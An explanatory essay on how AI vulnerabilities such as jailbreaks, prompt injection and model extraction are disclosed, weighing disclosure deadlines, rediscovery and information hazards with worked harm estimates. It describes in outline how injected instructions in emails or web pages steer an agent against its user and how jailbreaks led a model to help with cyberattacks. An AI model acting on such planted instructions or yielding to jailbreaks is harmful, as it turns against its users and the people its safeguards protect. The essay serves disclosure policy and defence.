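# Disclosing AI Vulnerabilities: Professional Norm, Legal Duty and the Risk of Publishing Too Early

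## What does it mean to disclose an AI vulnerability, and where do the customs come from?

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about a weakness in a computer system so that someone can repair it or guard against it. Security researchers have developed its customs for ordinary software since the late 1980s and now apply them, with some difficulty, to AI. An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI model, or in the software around it, that lets someone break a security or safety rule.

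Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should block, and it works on three companies' models. She can keep quiet, which leaves users exposed to whoever finds it next. She can write privately to the companies and hope that all three act. She can take the finding to a government agency. Or she can post it on social media that evening, where attackers will read it too.

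Many people choose the public post, partly because there is no obvious place to send a report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that even experienced researchers struggle to work out where to send a report. Several times, researchers asked them where to report a flaw that affected more than one developer. Often it had to go to several places, each with its own form, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Companies do not by default pass reports to their competitors, so the researcher with the three-company jailbreak has to notify each company herself.

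### The parties

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has spent decades passing reports between the people who find vulnerabilities and the companies that must fix them. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* distinguishes the parties by what they do. A finder discovers the weakness and usually reports it. The maker, called the "vendor" in most standards, built or maintains the product. A deployer runs the product and has to install the fix. A coordinator such as CERT/CC steps in when a case involves many makers or when the finder and maker disagree. Users carry most of the risk and usually learn of it last. The state funds coordinators, receives reports, runs its own vulnerable systems and can prosecute a finder.

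AI products blur some of these distinctions. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which people can use through a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Anthropic is the maker in every case but the deployer only in some. A company that hosts its own model can change it for everyone at once. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its maker cannot recall or update every copy, and each person who runs a copy is a deployer.

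The finder also has options between publishing everything and staying silent. CERT/CC describes two. In private disclosure, the maker warns only its own customers, which CERT/CC notes seldom works for widely used or open-source software. In limited disclosure, the public learns enough to take precautions, but the finder withholds technical details that would speed an attack. It is hard to judge how well complete silence works, because there is no data on vulnerabilities that were successfully kept secret.

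### Three kinds of AI vulnerability

Some AI vulnerabilities are ordinary software bugs. A chatbot has a login page, a database and third-party code, like any other web service. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, cite entries in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list for TensorFlow and PyTorch, two code libraries that much of machine learning runs on. The CVE list is a public catalogue, managed by the non-profit MITRE, that gives each known software vulnerability a number. Engineers can usually reproduce such a bug, correct the code and ship a patch, so the existing customs for disclosing software vulnerabilities apply unchanged.

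In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system then acts against its user or operator. The damage depends on what the system has permission to do. A model that only summarises text will write a bad summary, but one with access to a mailbox or a command line can send emails or run code for the attacker. Cattell and colleagues cite a 2023 CVE entry in which an attack through a language model let an outsider run code remotely. Responsibility is often split because one company trained the model that followed the planted instruction and another connected it to the tools.

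Model-level flaws lie in the trained model itself. They include jailbreaks, among them the universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of forbidden requests. They also include extraction, where an attacker questions the model to recover private training data or the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). In a related attack, someone with enough examples, and the scores that a product from the security company Proofpoint gave them, could train a copycat model and use it to plan an attack. That case received a CVE number, the first for a problem caused by a machine-learning model. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC issued a public note, but the case got no CVE number. The cataloguers had little precedent. Repair is also difficult, because it may require retraining the model.

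### From secrecy to deadlines

The older instinct was to keep a system's design secret. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the case against secrecy to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even after the enemy has stolen the design. They concede that hiding a system makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has announced it.

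In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread through research and defence computers in the United States. According to Communications of the ACM, the Computer Emergency Response Team dates from 14 November. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the team a month later (DARPA, 1988). It reasoned that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house, so the team's coordination centre would maintain a network of experts, site managers, officials and industry contacts. Part of the team's job was to be a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities.

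Researchers shared their findings on mailing lists such as Bugtraq and in online magazines. That culture produced full disclosure, the practice of publishing every detail at once without waiting for the maker to fix the flaw. Users could then protect themselves, and publicity put pressure on makers that had ignored private letters. Critics feared premature publication, the release of usable attack details before the people at risk can protect themselves. A paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes a heated argument that ran for almost a decade and produced the term "responsible disclosure". That term implies that anyone who publishes on other terms is irresponsible, and most people now call the compromise "coordinated disclosure". The finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Until then the flaw is under an embargo, an agreed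 period during which everyone who knows of it keeps it private.

CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October 2000 it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still withhold exploits, the working methods or programs that use a vulnerability. The 45-day embargo remains in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* today, with exceptions. CERT/CC will probably publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing an industry standard or the core of an operating system. It may also decide not to publish.

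Google Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, gives makers 90 days to fix a vulnerability before it publishes the details. If the maker ships a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days to cover the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and users receiving it. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* also lets a maker that is nearly ready ask for 14 more days, and it shortens the 90 days to 7 when someone is already attacking real users. Willis (2025) announced a trial in July of that year under which the team names the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, but gives no technical detail.

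Disclosure deadlines exist because an open-ended embargo leaves the timing to the maker, and the finder's only threat is to break the embargo. With a fixed date, a finder who would have published immediately has a reason to wait, because she knows when she can publish. A maker who would have put off the repair knows when customers will hear of the flaw. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had let makers choose the timing for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. (The team calls that older arrangement "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", a narrower sense than usual.) Delay would matter less if only the finder and the maker knew of the flaw, but the team reports growing evidence that attackers find or buy many of the same bugs.

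Its record is good. Of 1,927 vulnerabilities handled between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, while the other 60 became public without a patch. These are the team's own figures, with no comparison group, and the team acknowledges that some makers have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline. A deadline from Google seems to work, but it is less clear that one from an unknown graduate student would work as well. CERT/CC chose its 45-day deadline long before large language models existed, so it did not account for the time needed to retrain one.

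Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission cover the maker's side of the custom. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), numbered 29147, covers how a maker should receive reports from outsiders and tell users about remedies. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), numbered 30111, covers the steps in between, when the company checks the report, develops the repair and guards against early leaks. ISO/IEC leave makers a good deal of freedom. Under 29147, a maker's public policy must include only a preferred means of contact, and a disclosure timeline is optional. ISO/IEC confirmed 29147 in 2024 and have since listed it for revision. The companion standard has also been listed for revision since September 2025.

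### Norm, contract and legal duty

These deadlines are not legally binding. Coordinated disclosure is a norm, which people follow to protect their reputations and because they expect to deal with each other again. Makers respond faster to a finder who has honoured an embargo before, and finders may publish the next flaw without warning a maker that threatens them. CERT/CC bases its advice on this reciprocity. It recommends assuming that anyone who reports a flaw means well, not surprising the other side, and rewarding good conduct rather than punishing bad. The international standard is also voluntary and is meant for makers who "choose to practice vulnerability disclosure".

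A contract binds only those who agreed to it, but a court can enforce it. Many finders enter one through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports, often on conditions that can include silence. Finders may also have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal specified information. CERT/CC advises people to consider an NDA's legal effect before they report anything. A company's disclosure policy sets out how outsiders may test, report and publish, and often mixes custom with contract. It may include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue good-faith researchers who keep to set conditions. Legislators can also create a safe harbour in law.

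A legal duty applies whether or not anyone agreed to it. The legal duties that Cattell and colleagues list fall on institutions. Civilian US government agencies must have disclosure policies, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to set up a process for coordinated disclosure. The duty to run such a process does not require people who find vulnerabilities to use it.

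The three-company jailbreak shows how duties under contract and custom can conflict. If the researcher joined one company's bounty programme, she may be contractually bound to keep the flaw secret, while her duties to the other two companies rest only on custom. Because the same technique works on all three models, publishing it as a flaw in the other two would in effect disclose it for the first.

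### Do AI flaws need rules of their own?

All of this assumes agreement on what counts as a vulnerability. Cattell and colleagues think people often cannot agree on this for AI, and they propose a separate process called coordinated flaw disclosure. It covers flaws, which they define as any unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and limits a model's makers set for it.

Cattell and colleagues begin with the errors that models are expected to make. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is worth little, and even thousands may only call for more training data. A report of a repeatable way to get past the filter is worth more. An ordinary exploit either works or fails, but many claims about a model are about rates, so someone has to check the statistics. Other harms fall outside the CVE definition, which covers damage to confidentiality, integrity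 or availability. They imagine a model that an auditor has certified as unbiased, in which someone later finds bias against a group the auditor never examined. Members of that group need to know, and the company deserves a chance to correct the model. But the finding may itself rest on a skewed sample, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

They propose that makers publish fuller model cards, the documents that describe what a model is for, so that everyone has a baseline. The scope would widen over time to include common uses the maker did not foresee. An automated process would help reproduce reported problems, and an independent panel would settle disputes. The weakness is that the maker writes the baseline, so a company that describes its model narrowly has fewer flaws to answer for. The proposal's remedies are the panel and the widening scope, but it was published before its pilot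 had run.

The opposing view is that any flaw that breaks a security policy is a vulnerability, whatever its technical cause. ISO/IEC define a vulnerability as a behaviour or set of conditions that "violates an implicit or explicit security policy", which covers faults in trained weights as well as in code. A jailbreak that defeats a maker's stated safeguards would already qualify. Dempsey and Grotto take a similar view in the working paper *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*. They propose applying existing disclosure policy to machine learning, partly to alert organisations that do not know their systems are vulnerable. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* is a thought experiment about giving CVE numbers to machine-learning flaws. One practical obstacle it identifies is that the academics who know about the flaws have no clear line of communication to the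 people who run the systems.

The two positions are closer than they look. Longpre and colleagues keep the word "flaw" but define it much as ISO/IEC define a vulnerability, as conditions that allow someone or something to violate a policy. They extend the policy from security to safety and other undesirable effects, and a flaw need not involve an attacker. This definition is better than one tied to the maker's intent, and it suggests where special rules would be useful. With jailbreaks, prompt injection and extraction, an adversary could benefit from the details, so the old questions of whom to tell and in what order still apply. With bias or a high error rate, there is usually no adversary to exploit the details, so an embargo protects little. The hard part is establishing whether the report is true, and an independent panel would help with that.

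Neither position settles how widely the researcher should share her jailbreak before she publishes, and the two best-known models of good practice differ on this. CERT/CC will brief any trusted party who can help with the solution, often including makers whose products are unaffected. Google Project Zero by default tells only the maker responsible for the fix, because it has seen wider sharing under embargo lead to leaks and slower patches.

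## When does publishing a flaw help attackers more than defenders?

If the researcher posts her jailbreak, which works on three companies' models, both people who build safeguards and people who want help with a crime can read it. Whether the post does more harm than good depends on how much each group learns from it and what each can do with that knowledge.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of his categories fit security flaws well. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or, in the researcher's case, the exact wording of her prompt. An idea hazard doesn't require those details, because a capable reader can work them out, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough help. An attention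 hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because experts who discuss the most dangerous method spare an attacker from having to find it among countless others.

The post would help attackers even with the prompt deleted, because they would learn that a single technique defeats three companies' safeguards and would know where to look.

Secrecy can also do harm, and Bostrom is wary of it. Clumsy suppression draws attention to the secret. *Spycatcher*, which he calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of information are so large. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. A company that asks for silence about its own product's failures has such an interest, even when its safety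 argument is sound. But Bostrom set out to catalogue the harms information can cause, and he left open how to weigh them against its benefits.

### What each side gains

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing research that people could misuse will, on balance, increase or reduce the misuse. They take the term "offence-defence balance" from international relations, where it means the relative ease of attacking and defending, usually with a particular weapon, and apply it to a piece of knowledge. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so finding that publication would increase misuse is a reason against publishing but does not settle the matter.

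Publication helps attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing of it from one another. It also helps them little if they cannot use what they read. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment or years of training. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers, since the design of a detection system shows them what to evade.

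Publishing a flaw most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it. Who falls in the zone depends on what the author releases. A scientific insight helps experts who had not quite reached it, and working code helps people who could not have written it. A jailbreak that anyone can copy and paste takes almost no skill to use, so the zone includes almost everyone who could not have discovered it. A description of the principle behind the jailbreak would mostly help people who already experiment with models.

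How much publication helps defenders also depends on what they already knew. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew of this one, but redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. Publication can also lead more people to work on a defence. These benefits are small unless an effective defence is possible and can reach the people at risk at a reasonable cost. For example, a company can change a website's code for everyone at once, but door locks have to be replaced one at a time.

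Makers of ordinary software can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe think these facts together make a reasonable case for public disclosure, at least once the maker has had time to prepare.

In other fields, publishing a flaw helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher from computer security, where publishing was normal, published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He acknowledged that no simple and complete remedy existed short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Publishing helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, because the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

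Researchers sometimes argue that holding back a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have each researcher ask what rule she would like the whole field to follow, since otherwise everyone can publish because somebody else would have. That is sound advice for setting a norm, but it is less convincing in a single case, where a finder may know that a rival's paper comes out tomorrow and that her silence will protect nobody after that.

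### Does AI differ from software?

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. Their main reason is that people who misuse AI often exploit social habits, which are harder to fix than code. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is too useful to abandon.

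The usual defense against AI-generated fakes is software that detects them, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this will be enough. One of their examples is Grover, a 2019 model built to generate fake news articles so that researchers could study them. When its developers filtered Grover's articles through their own detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector was retrained on many of them. Even a detector that works may be impractical. Detecting cloned voices could require monitoring private calls, and some real people would be flagged as fakes. Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that the defender is often a large technology company with its own AI researchers. Such a company is the most likely to have made the discovery already, so it may learn less from publication than an attacker with few resources would.

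In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. Several people who released language models that year disagreed. Rowan Zellers, who helped develop the model Grover, argued that malicious actors could easily build such a model themselves and that defenders needed to understand the attack. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, wrote that researchers needed access to these tools to guard against them, and compared this with security research. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, reproduced GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

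Shevlane and Dafoe reply that it is a mistake to consider only the most capable wrongdoers. A state that runs disinformation campaigns may be able to rebuild a model from a paper, but many smaller groups cannot. This seems right, and it weakens any claim that withholding is useless just because somebody could get around it.

It is less of a problem for Hall and colleagues' argument from the history of computer security. They value papers about attacks because they teach other designers what to avoid, which a private letter to one company cannot do. But they expect a good paper to add some insight or a way to reduce the damage, as well as describe the attack, and they note that the security community generally prefers disclosure in stages to immediate release. Their argument supports publishing eventually and is compatible with an embargo.

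Shevlane and Dafoe's AI examples also differ from the researcher's problem. In their examples, someone uses a working system for a bad purpose, and the weak point lies in society. A jailbreak defeats a particular company's safeguard. A company that hosts its own model can update it for everyone at once, which makes a defence easier to spread than it is for most desktop software, but it is unclear whether an effective defence exists.

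### Would attackers have found it anyway?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla framed rediscovery, the chance that someone else will find the same flaw, as a question that could be tested with data. He imagined a researcher who is the first to find a flaw in a widely used program. If she tells the maker, it ships a fix and announces the flaw at the same time. Attackers read the announcement and break into machines whose owners are slow to install the fix, causing damage P. If she says nothing and nobody else ever finds the flaw, it does no damage. If an attacker does find it, he and his associates exploit it secretly for a while, causing damage S. Then someone notices, the maker announces the flaw and issues a fix, and attacks on unpatched machines cause damage P as before.

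Let p be the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. Reporting it lowers the expected cost of break-ins only if

p × (S + P) > P

This condition is hard to meet. p must be above 50 per cent if the secret phase does as much damage as the public one, and above 91 per cent if it does a tenth as much. Rescorla expected the secret phase to do less damage, because fewer attackers know of the flaw and an administrator somewhere would notice heavy use of it.

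To estimate p, he examined 1,391 vulnerabilities found between 1997 and 2002. He reasoned that if finders are using up a limited stock of flaws, discoveries should slow down as a program ages, and any particular flaw has a good chance of being found again. If the stock is effectively endless, two people will rarely find the same flaw. He saw only very weak evidence of a slowdown. On the assumptions most favourable to disclosure, half the flaws in a program would be found in about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion at all.

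He then considered what would follow if attackers eventually found every flaw. Delay would still have value, because people prefer a later loss to an earlier one. For reporting to be worthwhile, discovery by an attacker would have to cause 12 per cent more harm than discovery by a researcher if society discounts future harm at 3 per cent a year, and 52 per cent more if the discount rate is 12 per cent.

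Practitioners objected at once. On a mailing list that June, Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that in his experience different people do tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough. A year later, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment challenged Rescorla's data, which recorded dates imprecisely, omitted many flaws and took no account of how many people were looking for them. He built a cleaner record for the OpenBSD operating system and found signs that its stock of flaws was shrinking, though he and a colleague subsequently found that the decline started later and was slower than he had first estimated. He also examined patch announcements and vulnerability reports, chiefly for Microsoft products, and found that people often rediscovered flaws independently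 and fairly quickly. He considered neither result conclusive.

Ozment has the better data, and rediscovery is clearly too common to ignore. But he did not show that it reaches the levels Rescorla's inequality requires when exploitation does little harm while the flaw is secret. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* supports the same general point by modeling a contest between software makers, users and a hacker. In that model, disclosing a vulnerability can be the best policy only when the hacker needs few resources to search for unknown ones. If he needs many, disclosure gives him a vulnerability he probably would not have found.

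Rescorla made exceptions that matter for AI. If attackers are already using a flaw, disclosure has an immediate benefit to weigh against its harm. Research into new classes of flaw may also be worthwhile, since his argument applies mainly to routine reports of another flaw of a known type. The balance of benefit and harm also changes if a maker can repair a flaw without revealing it. He doubted that makers of desktop software could hide a repair for long, because attackers were rumoured to study patches to see what had changed.

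A company that hosts its own AI model can fix flaws quietly much more easily, because outsiders cannot inspect the change and users have nothing to install. P could therefore fall close to zero, which can make a private report worthwhile even if rediscovery is unlikely. Rescorla's inequality is thus a stronger objection to publishing a flaw than to reporting it privately.

### Choosing a deadline

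A private letter to the company only helps if the company acts on it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a social planner, such as CERT/CC, that decides how long to give a software maker before publishing a flaw. Developing a patch slowly costs the maker less than developing it quickly, and other people bear most of the harm in the meantime. The planner's policy indirectly affects the speed and quality of the patch.

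In Ozment's summary of an early version of the model, the chance that an attacker has rediscovered the flaw rises over time. Neither immediate publication nor permanent silence is best for society. Without a deadline makers patch too slowly, so the planner should set one shorter than they would like. The planner must also be willing to publish when a maker misses the date, accepting some attacks to keep the threat believable. These results hold even when some users fail to install the patch. Ozment objects that Arora and colleagues do not properly weigh the harm of early disclosure against the risk of rediscovery.

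An example with invented numbers shows how those two forces oppose each other. Suppose a flaw does *a* units of harm per day while only independent finders know of it, and 20 units per day once it is public but still unfixed. The harm stops when the fix arrives.

Without a deadline, the maker takes 200 days, so the total harm is 200*a*.

With a 90-day deadline, the maker finishes the fix on day 80 with probability 0.9, and the total harm is 80*a*. Otherwise it finishes on day 120, and the harm is *a* per day for the 90 days before publication and 20 per day for the 30 days after, or 90*a* + 600. The expected harm is 0.9 × 80*a* + 0.1 × (90*a* + 600) = 81*a* + 60.

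With a 30-day deadline, the maker hurries more but misses the date more often. It finishes on day 25 with probability 0.6 and otherwise on day 60. The expected harm is 0.6 × 25*a* + 0.4 × (30*a* + 600), or 27*a* + 240.

| Policy | Expected harm | If *a* = 1 | If *a* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 200*a* | 200 | 1,000 |
| 90-day deadline | 81*a* + 60 | 141 | 465 |
| 30-day deadline | 27*a* + 240 | 267 | 375 |

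When few attackers find the flaw by themselves (*a* = 1), the 90-day deadline is best, and the 30-day deadline is worse than having none. When many do (*a* = 5), the 30-day deadline is best. The 90-day deadline is best for any value of *a* between about 0.5 and 3.3. Below that range it is better to set no deadline, and above it the 30-day deadline is better. Faster rediscovery favours a shorter deadline because each day without disclosure does more harm.

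Immediate publication can also be the better choice, but only if it leads to a very quick repair. At 20 per day, the maker would have to finish the repair within about 7 days to match the best result for *a* = 1, and within about 19 days for *a* = 5.

The example omits the patch gap, assumes that a hurried fix works as well as a careful one, and involves only one maker. Ozment describes a related model by Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan, in which the best deadline depends on how hard the flaw is to patch, how dangerous it is and what kind of people use the product. They find that when a flaw affects several makers, no disclosure policy can guarantee that all of them will fix it.

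### When no fix arrives

Now suppose the maker cannot fix the flaw. For each day the product stays in use, attackers do *a* units of damage if the flaw is secret and 20 if it has been published. Over a year with *a* = 1, the total damage is 365 if the flaw stays secret, 5,590 if it is published on day 90 and 6,730 if it is published on day 30. With *a* = 5, the totals are 1,825, 5,950 and 6,850. Rediscovery narrows the differences, but the order stays the same until *a* reaches 20, when attackers do as much damage without publication as with it.

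Disclosure deadlines rest on the argument that publishing a flaw, or threatening to, gets it fixed sooner. That argument fails when no fix is possible. The threat then achieves nothing, publication only does harm, and a shorter deadline makes that harm start sooner.

Publishing a flaw can help even without a repair, because people who know of it can change how they use the product. In the example, their caution would have to prevent 95 per cent of the public harm to justify full publication when *a* = 1, and 75 per cent when *a* = 5. Whether caution can prevent that much depends on who is at risk. Someone who learns that an email assistant is open to prompt injection can disconnect it from her mailbox. With a jailbreak, however, the user is often the attacker, and the people he might hurt may never have heard of the model.

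Publication can also help defence researchers learn how to build the next model better, even if nobody can repair this one. Hall and colleagues claim this benefit for attack papers. The example leaves it out because it follows only one flaw in one product.

The third remaining reason to publish is to put pressure on deployment. A maker that cannot repair a feature can still switch it off, limit who may use it or delay the next release, and its customers and regulators can push it to do so. At *a* = 1, immediate publication would do less harm than a year of silence if it got the product withdrawn within 18 days. At *a* = 5, the limit would be 91 days. This is probably the strongest case for publishing a flaw with no fix, but it relies on the maker or a regulator acting quickly, which a finder cannot count on.

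None of these purposes obviously requires a working exploit. A user deciding whether to disconnect her mailbox needs to know that the danger is real, and so does a regulator. Defence researchers need more detail, but the finder could share it privately with a smaller group. Rescorla cites earlier work which found that break-ins were relatively rare when only a description of a flaw was public, and that they rose sharply once tools to exploit it appeared. The figure of 20 per day therefore depends partly on how much the finder releases.

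### Why flaws in models can resemble that case

Many flaws in AI models can be only partly fixed. One reason is that a language model normally chooses its words by sampling from a range of likely continuations, so the same prompt may produce a refusal one time and a forbidden answer the next. There is usually no faulty line of code to correct. The maker can train the model to refuse more often, but cannot easily prove that it will always refuse. If further training cuts a technique's success rate from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts still has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

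Makers also put filters around the model, which check what users ask and what the model is about to answer. A filter can quickly stop a known technique, but it doesn't remove the cause, because the model still has the dangerous knowledge and can still be led to reveal it. An attacker may get through with a variation that the filter does not recognise. The maker can widen the filter, but then it blocks more legitimate questions, such as those from a chemistry teacher.

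*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives some idea of how many variations there may be. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Another recent universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model when they wrote in August, to help with cyberattacks.

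Those numbers complicate Rescorla's argument. He asked whether an attacker would find the same flaw, but someone who wants a forbidden answer can use any jailbreak that works. If there are hundreds and they are easy to find, publishing one gives a competent attacker little that he could not find himself, and fixing one takes little away from him. Publication then mainly helps people who would not have bothered to search. Working jailbreaks are presumably scarcer for the two models that resisted, so each one is worth more to an attacker and publishing it does more harm.

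The same attack can also work on several companies' models, probably because the companies train them on similar material by similar methods. A patch for one company's website normally protects everyone who uses that website. But if an attack works on three companies' models, a filter at one does not protect customers of the other two, so when it becomes safe to publish depends on the slowest company to respond.

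Flaws in open-weight models are the clearest case of flaws without a complete fix, because the maker cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. In terms of the worked example, the harm from those copies never drops to zero. Publication may matter less for these models, though, because a person with the weights can remove outside filters or retrain the model to stop refusing, so a skilled attacker may not need a jailbreak. The copies that most need protection are those in products run by well-meaning companies, where outsiders can type prompts but cannot change the weights.

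According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google says that programmes for disclosing jailbreaks are the wrong solution because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this. They say some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, and that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a technique. If they are right, the worked example applies again in its original form, because the maker can finish a fix within weeks and a deadline gives it a reason to. A private report with a few examples would give the maker most of what it needs, and would be worth sending to all three companies. Google's argument would also look weaker, because a feedback button that collects individual bad answers has no place to explain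 the method that produced them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim is plausible for hosted models, but they give no figures to support it. It is also narrower than it may sound, because blocking a class of jailbreaks stops variants of a known technique but not the next class. They write that researchers consistently find new ways around the safeguards of leading models. Google can be right that the underlying weakness will take years to remove and still be wrong to reject reports for that reason. On a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, even a very good filter helps only if the person running the model installs it.

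## What happens in practice when a flaw becomes public before it is fixed?

The worked example assumed that attackers do far more damage once a flaw is public. For about twenty years, researchers have counted attacks on ordinary software around the date a flaw is published, and the counts mostly support this. It has been harder to show that publication causes the rise in attacks, because a flaw's details, its fix and the first tools for exploiting it often come out within days of each other.

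### The older software record

Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang, who helped build the deadline model, also studied real attacks with Anand Nandkumar. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006) used honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks, to compare flaws that were still secret, public without a patch, and public with one. On average, the patched flaws drew the most attacks. When a patch revealed a previously secret flaw, attacks jumped and then tailed off. When a patch arrived for a flaw that was already public, attacks fell. Makers may be quickest to patch the flaws that attackers most want, which would bias the comparison. Honeypots also tend to catch indiscriminate attackers and miss careful ones who save a secret flaw for a chosen target.

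*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Telang, Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, estimated that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This directly supports deadlines, although the flaws that become public early may be ones that makers would have fixed quickly anyway.

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, in *Before We Knew It* (2012), searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files that used a flaw before anyone had announced it. They found 18 such flaws. Attackers had used them for 312 days on average before disclosure, but the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 afterwards. Attackers were already using all 18 flaws, so they are a poor sample of flaws in general. Part of the increase may also have come from the original attackers using a flaw more freely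 once it was no longer worth keeping secret.

Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) comes closest to isolating the effect of publication. It compares flaws that finders published in full at once with flaws that went through a more limited process. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner and reached more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks was about the same. Finders chose which route to take, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of flaws. Taken at face value, the result means that early publication mostly leaves defenders less time, which matters a great deal if a fix is on its way but much less otherwise.

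### Counts from 2026

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, examined records from January 2025 to August 2026 and concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and attack. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), the number of flaws disclosed each month more than doubled in 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google's threat analysts saw attackers use 141 flaws in those eight months, or 0.23 per cent of those disclosed, compared with 127 flaws in the whole of 2025.

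The analysts distinguish zero-days from n-days. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the findings, defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers use before the maker knows of it, and an n-day as one that is already public and patched. A flaw that its finder publishes early fits neither definition, because it is public but has no patch. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives the monthly averages. The last row of the table is the result of a subtraction that assumes the total includes the zero-days.

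| Exploited flaws, average per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Others | 2.5 | 7 |

On these numbers, attackers were already using about three in five of the exploited flaws before the maker knew of them, so publication cannot have prompted the first attacks on those flaws. The number of other exploited flaws nearly tripled. Google's analysts think attackers may be using language models to study patches and announcements, because that is easier than finding new flaws. Zero-days also rose, after staying fairly steady from 2023 to 2025. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The eight-month average of eleven a month would come to 132 over a full year, but August alone brought 22, about a quarter of the eight-month total.

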